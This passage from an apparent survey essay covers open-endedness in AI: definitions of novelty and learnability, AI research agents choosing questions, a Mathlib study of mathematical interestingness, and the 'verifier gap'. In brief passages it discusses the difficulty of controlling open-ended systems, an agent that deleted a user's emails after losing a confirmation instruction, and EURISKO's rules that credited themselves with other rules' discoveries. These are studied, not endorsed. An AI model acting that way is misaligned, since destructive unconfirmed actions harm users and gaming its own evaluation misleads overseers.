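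This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a language model to set goals in a person's place. It is weaker evidence against OMNI, which asks a model to predict what people would find interesting. A model could do that well even if its own choices are repetitive. The experiment's main comparison used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Two other studies found partial agreement between models and people. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), people rated tasks invented by a language model as more fun and novel than those invented by other people, but the model's tasks were less often social or physical. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a program that searches for results that greatly change a language model's beliefs. About two-thirds of such results also surprised people. A program guided by a language model's judgments would often explore things that people find interesting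 too, but it could neglect whole kinds of activity that people value.

### New and learnable, but to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a system as open-ended to an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer (*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, 2024).

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products. The two conditions are:

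- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ for which ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose that after seeing 10 products, an observer has an expected error of 5 in predicting product 20 and 8 in predicting product 40. The later product is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If the error for product 40 falls from 8 to 3 after the observer has seen 30 products, the observer has learned from the earlier ones, as learnability requires.

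The definition excludes the noisy television. An observer soon learns that static is random, and after that no future screen is harder to predict than any other, so there is no novelty. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels may produce novelty, but earlier channels do not help the observer predict later ones.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. The designs are new to a mouse, but it cannot learn from them. An alien with far more knowledge could understand them but would find nothing new. An engineering student finds them both new and learnable, so the system is open-ended only to the student.

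The definition takes interest into account through the choice of which prediction errors to count. A program that lays out silverware in ever more complicated patterns could be open-ended for an observer who tries to predict the position of every fork, but it would soon stop being new to one who only predicts whether the table is ready for dinner. Neither observer is mistaken, so a designer who wants an open-ended learner must also decide whose predictions count and what they should be about.

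Hughes and colleagues give people priority as observers, because the aim is to produce things of value to people. They also suggest putting a "proxy observer" inside the system to guide it on people's behalf, and cite OMNI as early evidence that this can work. Molinaro and colleagues' results show the risk that a system could keep satisfying its proxy long after people had lost interest.

A system can also exceed what its observer is able to learn. Someone reading ever more advanced Wikipedia articles eventually forgets the earlier ones, and further reading then no longer makes the next article easier. A system may instead run out of novelty. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on billions of game-like tasks, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

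### Novelty and control

The feature that makes a system open-ended also makes it hard to control. To explain why, Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what a designer wants, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In most machine learning, the reward fairly closely matches what the designer wants, such as accuracy for a program that classifies pictures, but in an open-ended search it is a guess about what will lead to good results. The agents may also pursue something other than what the search rewards. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use contraception.

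Ecoffet and colleagues do not consider every such gap a failure. They argue that much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because people do not simply maximize their number of descendants. A designer who forced every agent to pursue exactly what the search rewarded might lose the most valuable results. They compare two societies trying to invent a technology. The one that lets scientists study anything and publish everything may publish the design of a weapon, while the one that assigns every project and restricts what scientists can share may never invent the technology.

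In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the novelty condition. Under that condition, some later product will be harder to predict whatever an observer has seen so far, so a safety test on today's products may reveal little about next month's. They add that a model of interestingness may not reflect people's values, so the system could produce results that are new but misleading.

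Sheth and colleagues argue that a system cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety at once. Designers could limit how complicated each new product is, keep the search close to known safe behaviour, or have people approve what the system builds on next. Each of these slows the search or makes its results less novel. They accept more risk in art and games than in drug discovery, and they do not call for broad limits on open-ended research.

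Their argument is convincing about prediction but less so about harm, because a product can be surprising and harmless. OMNI-EPIC's robot may attempt tasks that nobody foresaw, but it can only drive, turn and jump in a simulator. Limiting what a system can do outside the simulator may reduce novelty less than limiting what it can generate. Some of their examples also involve ordinary agents. In one, an agent lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and began deleting its user's emails. That is a failure of control, but the agent was carrying out a task, not looking for anything new.

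Hughes and colleagues point out that safety and usefulness partly coincide. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they cannot supervise it, and it no longer meets the definition of open-ended for them. They also warn that a system free to explore all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems, so people need ways to steer it towards results that are useful as well as safe.

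### Programs that choose their own research questions

By 2026 language-model agents could choose a research question, do the study and write it up. In Fujimura's system, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions in each run. It scored them itself for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and chose the one with the highest total. A second model criticized the top five. In five runs this criticism changed how the agent carried out the study but never its choice of question.

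Fujimura set only the general area, but this had a large effect. When the instructions specified computer science, the agent studied topics such as computer caches. After Fujimura replaced this with a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the agent's 15 candidates were about such problems, though other instructions had changed too. The agent's choices were also narrow. Four of the five final studies used the same kind of satellite data, although no run could see the others. Models from two other companies rated the five questions a little over 3 out of 5 on average. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged that the study's setup already gave away part of the result. Fujimura considers the choice of question the system's weakest point.

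*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a system in which six agents are given a broad question and choose how to approach it. They work separately and read one another's papers. A supervising agent holds them to their plans, and the system regularly prompts them to consider their work as a human researcher would. Du and Chung tested Station on three questions from recent papers, with the results hidden. It rediscovered 62.7 percent of the findings, compared with 15.4 percent for a system in which one agent directed the others.

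An author of one of the original papers then rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with that paper's findings. Three-quarters got 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concentrated on minor details. The author may have favoured the paper's approach, but Du and Chung also noticed that the agents preferred questions that were easy to investigate. They call this the streetlight effect, after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

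Other systems judge results in other ways. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) describes DiscoPER, which explores collections of data without a set question and requires every discovery to pass a statistical test. The test guards against chance patterns, but a real pattern can still be trivial, and experts cannot easily filter out the trivial ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a system that used automatic grading to select 77 results from about 6,500 candidate problems. Experts reviewed only 15 of the 77, and one of those was already known.

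Models are improving quickly at the later stages of research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure how much computing a model's experiments need to match an expert's result on a given problem. They found that the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the test supplies the problem, so it does not measure whether a model can find one worth solving.

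*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a research program for walking robots that leaves this choice to a stored model of one researcher's taste, which it uses whenever it has to decide what to try next or what to abandon. The paper argues that such decisions cannot come from the score the program optimizes, and that without outside direction the program tends to keep refining whatever already works best.

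## What mathematicians single out, and why new concepts are hard to judge

A program can borrow one researcher's taste, but mathematicians as a profession also record theirs when they put some theorems at the front of a paper, name a few, and cite others by number years later. Gangloff treated these choices as evidence of what mathematicians find interesting and tested whether anything visible in a new theorem predicts them. Gangloff's formulas had to match choices that many people had made for their own purposes, whereas FERMAT's only had to reach the items on one list.

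### Theorems that people marked, listed or named

Most of the data come from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. Gangloff took 237,115 theorems that people had written for it and recorded three ways in which someone had singled a theorem out:

- Marked: the writers of a file put the theorem under the heading "Main results" (3,205 theorems).
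- Listed: the theorem appears on one of four lists kept alongside the library, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate course.
- Named: a note beside the theorem calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems).

The three groups hardly overlap. For every theorem, Gangloff then computed 15 features that are available as soon as somebody has stated and proved it. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how improbable its wording is to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length compared with the statement's, or the longest chain of earlier results beneath it. One feature measures how widely a theorem draws on different subjects:

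H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the theorem's ingredients that come from subject k. A theorem that uses four results scores 0 if all four come from algebra, 1 if two come from algebra and two from topology, and 2 if each comes from a different subject.

Proofs are longer in some subjects than in others, so Gangloff converted each measurement to a percentile within the theorem's subject. A theorem's score is a weighted sum of these percentiles. HR also used a weighted sum, but its users had to choose the weights. Gangloff instead fitted the weights to people's selections in some files and tested them on other files.

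The test uses pairs of theorems from the same subject, one singled out and one not, and measures the fraction of pairs in which the singled-out theorem gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, Gangloff asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. The model did not see the theorems' names.

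| Basis of the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available once proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

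No single measurement did as well as all of them together, and each could go wrong on its own. Gangloff points out that a short statement may take pages of routine calculation to prove, whereas Euclid proved in a few lines that there are infinitely many primes.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the judge, which was given only the statement, while the features covered the proof. When the judge was also given the proof, it matched the features on marked and named theorems and did better on listed ones. Gangloff got similar results with a larger judge, Llama-3.1-70B. Both models date from 2024, so the near-tie does not show how models from late 2026 would compare.

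At a score of 0.783, the average marked theorem in a subject with 10,000 unmarked theorems would have about 2,200 of them ranked above it. A ranking method with this score could put a program's candidates in rough order, but it is too weak to be the only filter for a program like AM, which had about six reasonable tasks among 4,000.

For theorems, at least, an evaluator does not need to wait to see how a result is used later. Adding later use to the other features changed the scores by at most 0.003, so nearly everything the measurements could show about a theorem's appeal was already available when its author finished the proof.

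### How much of the taste is shared

Gangloff next fitted one set of weights to all three kinds of selection and measured how much predictive power each kind lost:

share kept = (score with shared weights − 0.5) ÷ (score with own weights − 0.5)

For marked theorems this is (0.758 − 0.5) ÷ (0.783 − 0.5), or 91 percent. It is 99 percent for listed theorems and 98 percent for named ones. The shared weights favour a theorem whose proof is long relative to its statement, rests on a deep chain of results and draws on several subjects. They also favour explicit hypotheses and statements unlike earlier ones.

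Separate weights for each subject, such as algebra or probability, did slightly worse than the common set. Individual mathematicians do differ in taste, but these differences are small compared with what they share. Gangloff estimated the preferences of 500 prolific authors from the results they chose to state in their introductions, using each half of an author's papers separately. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with at most 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same field.

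The agreement could come from the theorems themselves or from the similar education of the people judging them. Gangloff tested how far it extends by applying the Mathlib weights to two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, which different communities built on different logics. The weights scored 0.769 on Metamath's version of the 100 famous theorems, almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.778). But they scored 0.416, worse than guessing, on results with names like "commutative law". These laws are short and shallow, but many other results depend on them. AM and FERMAT both began among such facts, so weights fitted to a mature library might steer a program like them away from what it needs first.

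Gangloff also collected 20,144 ordinary papers from 2010 to 2018, with about 384,000 results, and tried to predict which results the authors had stated in their introductions. Features of the statement scored 0.529, features of the proof 0.626 and the judge 0.669. Ordinary papers leave implicit much of what Lean states explicitly, including many of the earlier results a proof depends on. The comparison was also harder because each main theorem was compared with the other results in its own paper. The judge scored 0.702 on papers that appeared after its release, so its performance was not simply due to having seen the papers in training.

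### Choosing among versions of one theorem

A program that has found a good theorem has usually also found several poor versions of it. If it can prove that there are infinitely many primes, it can also prove that there is a prime above 1,000 and that there are infinitely many odd primes. To imitate this, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variations of theorems that people had singled out. An automatic prover then removed the versions it could not prove. This left 1,467 groups, typically with six candidates each.

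New weights fitted to this task ranked the original theorem first in 55 percent of the groups, compared with 21 percent for guessing. However, nearly all of the success came from features that measured how predictable a statement was from the preceding text in its file. A person had written that text to lead up to the original theorem, so it revealed which statement was the original. Without those features, the figure fell to 33 percent, about the same as the judge's 34 percent.

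Even the remaining advantage seems to have come from patterns in the language model's output. When Gangloff fitted the weights without one type of variant and then tested them on that type, they did little better than chance on weaker versions and generalizations, and they ranked special cases above the original theorem in 84 percent of pairs.

This failure matters more for a discovery program than the good scores on whole libraries, because everything in a library, even an unmarked lemma in Mathlib, is something somebody thought worth writing down. AM also came up with A ∩ A = A, from which almost nothing follows, and a formula that separates main results from worthwhile lemmas may not distinguish a theorem like this from either.

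### Where selection and interest come apart

People also single out theorems for reasons other than how interesting they are. They cite a well-known author more often than an obscure one. They teach a theorem because it is easy to prove in class, and cite a technical lemma because their own proof needs it. An interesting result in a paper that few people read may get no attention.

Gangloff responds that these distortions affect different records. An author's fame can attract citations, for example, but it does not affect which theorems the writers of a Lean file list under "Main results". A pattern that appears in every record is therefore unlikely to come from any one distortion.

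That argument works less well against a bias that all the records share. The people who write introductions and maintain lists may be more conservative than their colleagues, as Gangloff acknowledges. Mathlib covers mostly undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, and none of the records represents scientists who use mathematics for modeling or computation. The records also don't include anyone's reasons for their choices. A program trained on them would learn what established mathematicians have tended to pick out. That is useful, but it may be a poor guide to an idea that changes what they pick out next.

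### Why a definition is harder to judge than a theorem

The result most relevant to concept discovery comes from Mathlib's definitions. The library's files list 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main definitions. Gangloff applied the same kind of features to these definitions, using the expression that defines a concept in place of the proof.

| Basis of the ranking | Theorems listed as main results | Main definitions |
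|---|---|---|
| Features available at the start | 0.783 | 0.609 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.677 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.549 |

The order reverses for definitions. Later use, the weakest guide to theorems, was the best guide to definitions. The judge was fairly good on theorems but only a little better than guessing on definitions.

The primes show why this might happen. HR defined them as the numbers with exactly two divisors, and could just as easily have defined those with exactly three, which are 4, 9, 25 and the other squares of primes. The two definitions have the same form and length, and take a program the same number of steps to construct. But many more theorems depend on the primes, and a program can't see those theorems from the definition alone.

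Gangloff also tested whether a definition's form helps predict which of the 7,577 definitions in Mathlib on July 1, 2024 would be in the most-used tenth in a recent version of the library. Form did not improve predictions that already accounted for how much each definition was used on that date. In predicting which definitions' use would grow fastest, form raised the score by 0.013, with a margin of error that included zero.

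These results don't prove that nobody can recognize a good definition early. The features were designed for theorems, and Gangloff suggests that a more systematic set might do better. A newer judge might also do better. Later use is also a modest predictor, at 0.677, and that score may be inflated. The writers of a file could have listed a definition as a main one because they already knew how much other work relied on it.

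### The verifier gap

Cao and Yang argue that better features would not fully solve the problem. In their terms, AI systems face a "verifier gap", meaning that they lack a way to decide which new concepts to keep when no existing test can measure the concepts' full value. The argument has four steps:

1. An evaluator scores a concept by what it does for tasks the evaluator can already represent.
2. A really new concept brings new tasks within reach.
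3. Much of the concept's value lies in those new tasks.
4. An evaluator fixed before the concept existed will therefore miss much of its value.

Negative numbers are an example of a concept that made forbidden operations meaningful. Suppose an evaluator rewards a program for solving subtraction problems about piles of stones. The program can solve 7 − 3 without negative numbers, and the evaluator treats 3 − 7 as a mistake because nobody can take seven stones from a pile of three. Adding negative numbers would not increase the program's reward and would make its vocabulary longer. Only someone who already accepts negative numbers would expect x + 7 = 3 to have a solution.

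Cao and Yang distinguish the difficulty of judging a new concept from slow feedback. A drug trial may take years, but the researchers know in advance what result would count as success. The standard for judging a new concept may depend on the concept itself.

In mathematics, the second step needs some qualification, because the new questions could be expressed all along, at least in principle. A mathematician can always replace a defined word with its definition, so any statement about primes is also a statement about divisors. Even −4 can be written as the pair (3, 7), standing for 3 − 7, with suitable rules for adding pairs.

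Expressing them can take an enormous amount of writing, though. If each of ten definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the original concept. Gangloff cites a study of Mathlib in which results stayed about the same length on the page while their full expansions grew exponentially with the depth of nesting. Cao and Yang's own formal test fits this weaker reading, because it only requires that a concept make some tasks solvable within a limited search. So a fixed evaluator could in theory predict a concept's value, but it might have to work through much of the mathematics the concept would lead to.

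Another objection to the last step is that an evaluator doesn't have to predict a concept's value if it can wait. Someone could have written the rule "keep whatever turns out to shorten many proofs" long before negative numbers were introduced, and still have used it eventually to recognize their value.

### Keeping concepts on trial

Both papers recommend waiting before judging a new concept. Gangloff suggests that a program accept a new definition on a trial basis, try building theorems with it, and decide later whether to keep it. Cao and Yang propose a store of such concepts that the program regularly prunes. A concept would stay if removing it made solutions longer, reduced performance or made some tasks impossible. Concepts that remained useful would become a permanent part of the system, for example through further training.

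Deleting a concept and checking whether proofs get longer is a safer test than counting how often the concept is used. A program can use "equal to itself" 500 times, but no proof gets longer without it. Removal would also have exposed H59, the EURISKO rule that put its name on other rules' discoveries, because the discoveries would have continued without it. The test can mislead when two concepts do the same job. Deleting either one does no harm while the other remains, so a program that tests them separately and then deletes both will lose something it needs. To avoid this, it has to delete one and then test the other again.

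The greater difficulty is the time it takes to test new concepts. A program that starts with only 100 concepts can add 51,000 more in its first round. Trying each new concept on ten tasks, at AM's speed of about ten seconds a task, would take 59 days. A modern computer would need far less time for that round, but later rounds add many more concepts.

The program therefore needs a quick estimate to decide which concepts get a trial. Cao and Yang call this a surrogate verifier, and suggest measures such as how much a concept shortens the description of what the program already knows. They cite EURISKO's self-crediting rules as a warning that a program may learn to satisfy the estimate without doing anything valuable, so the estimate has to be corrected whenever real results arrive. But quick estimates made at the start worked poorly on Mathlib's definitions, so a trial system that relied on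 them would probably reject some of its best concepts without trying them.

Cao and Yang's partial answer is to deliberately keep some concepts that seem useless. This happens without a plan in human science, because thousands of researchers follow their own curiosity and a few of their odd interests later become important. A population of exploring programs might do the same if the programs differed enough, but the language-model agents in Fujimura's and Molinaro's studies tended to make similar choices.

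Judging a concept by its use also requires users. In Mathlib, a definition becomes popular because many people with their own aims find it helpful. A program working alone chooses which concepts to build on, so its records of use partly reflect its own earlier choices. FERMAT's repeated return to "equals" may be an example. Tasks from outside would provide a more independent check, but the program would then depend again on a person to set its problems.

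### Four thousand problems that people had chosen

In 2026, AI systems became very good at solving problems that people set. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 papers with results on 372 open mathematics problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Most of the results took a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the primes. The formal version of the proof is 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel,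 *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026).

People had already judged each of these problems interesting enough to pose and to spend years on. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems on its list, a remarkable rate for open problems, but it did not have to pick them out from all the questions a mathematician could ask. Gangloff makes a similar point about the year's earlier results, which stayed within a mostly fixed set of concepts. For instance, the ideas behind the AI counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture were all in the existing literature, though nobody had combined them in that way.

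Still, work on a set problem can lead to something nobody asked for. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's last theorem at about the age of 11. He started with cubes and wrote down the differences between neighbouring ones, then the differences between those:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences again: 12, 18, 24
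- And again: 6, 6

He went on to other powers and found that the differences of nth powers always end in a constant, n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). He had failed to solve the problem but had found something new to study. A solver that went straight to a proof would have had no reason to look at the differences, and one that reported only its final answer would not have mentioned them.

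The letter that Gowers declined to sign is about this gap between answers and what people learn while finding them. Tao (2026) published it on September 11 in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, as a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to require new insight, which other mathematicians then simplified over many years until students could learn it. If a program can produce the solution without anyone gaining the insight, the solution is no longer a reliable sign of it. This is another example of Goodhart's law, here affecting a standard that mathematicians had used to judge their own work.

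*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, contains two criticisms. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that mathematicians have always used theorems they have not fully digested, and that machine-checked proofs give them more to build on. He also suggested that a flood of AI results might force them to decide what is "actually worth understanding". His description of mathematical practice is fair, but he leaves that decision to people. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results. He pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they produced, and asked why anyone should assume that AI will master proofs and stop there. Gangloff's scores come from two-year-old models, so they can't be used to answer Doğan's question.

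Any score based on difficulty misses part of what the medallists value. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, writes that one of his two best theorems is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right, and that the preliminaries are easier still. The hard part was finding the right way to set things up. HR would have given the theorem a low difficulty score, and Gangloff's shared weights might also have ranked it low, because they favour long proofs.

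Several people expect mathematicians to concentrate on that part. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes crediting a paper only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, such as choosing the problem and creating concepts. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, predicts more emphasis on research directions, new definitions and judging the significance of ideas. These views about how to divide the work are not evidence that AI will remain unable to do the human share.

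No AI system of 2026 appears to have been credited with a concept that mathematicians then adopted. This is weak evidence that these systems can't produce one, because adoption is slow. The medallists describe ideas that took decades or centuries to become common tools, and a definition from October could hardly have reached a textbook by December. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in the 372 sets of results, once they understood them. A useful concept may already be in one of those papers as a step in a proof. OpenAI had asked its model for solutions, so someone else would have to notice that the step was worth naming.
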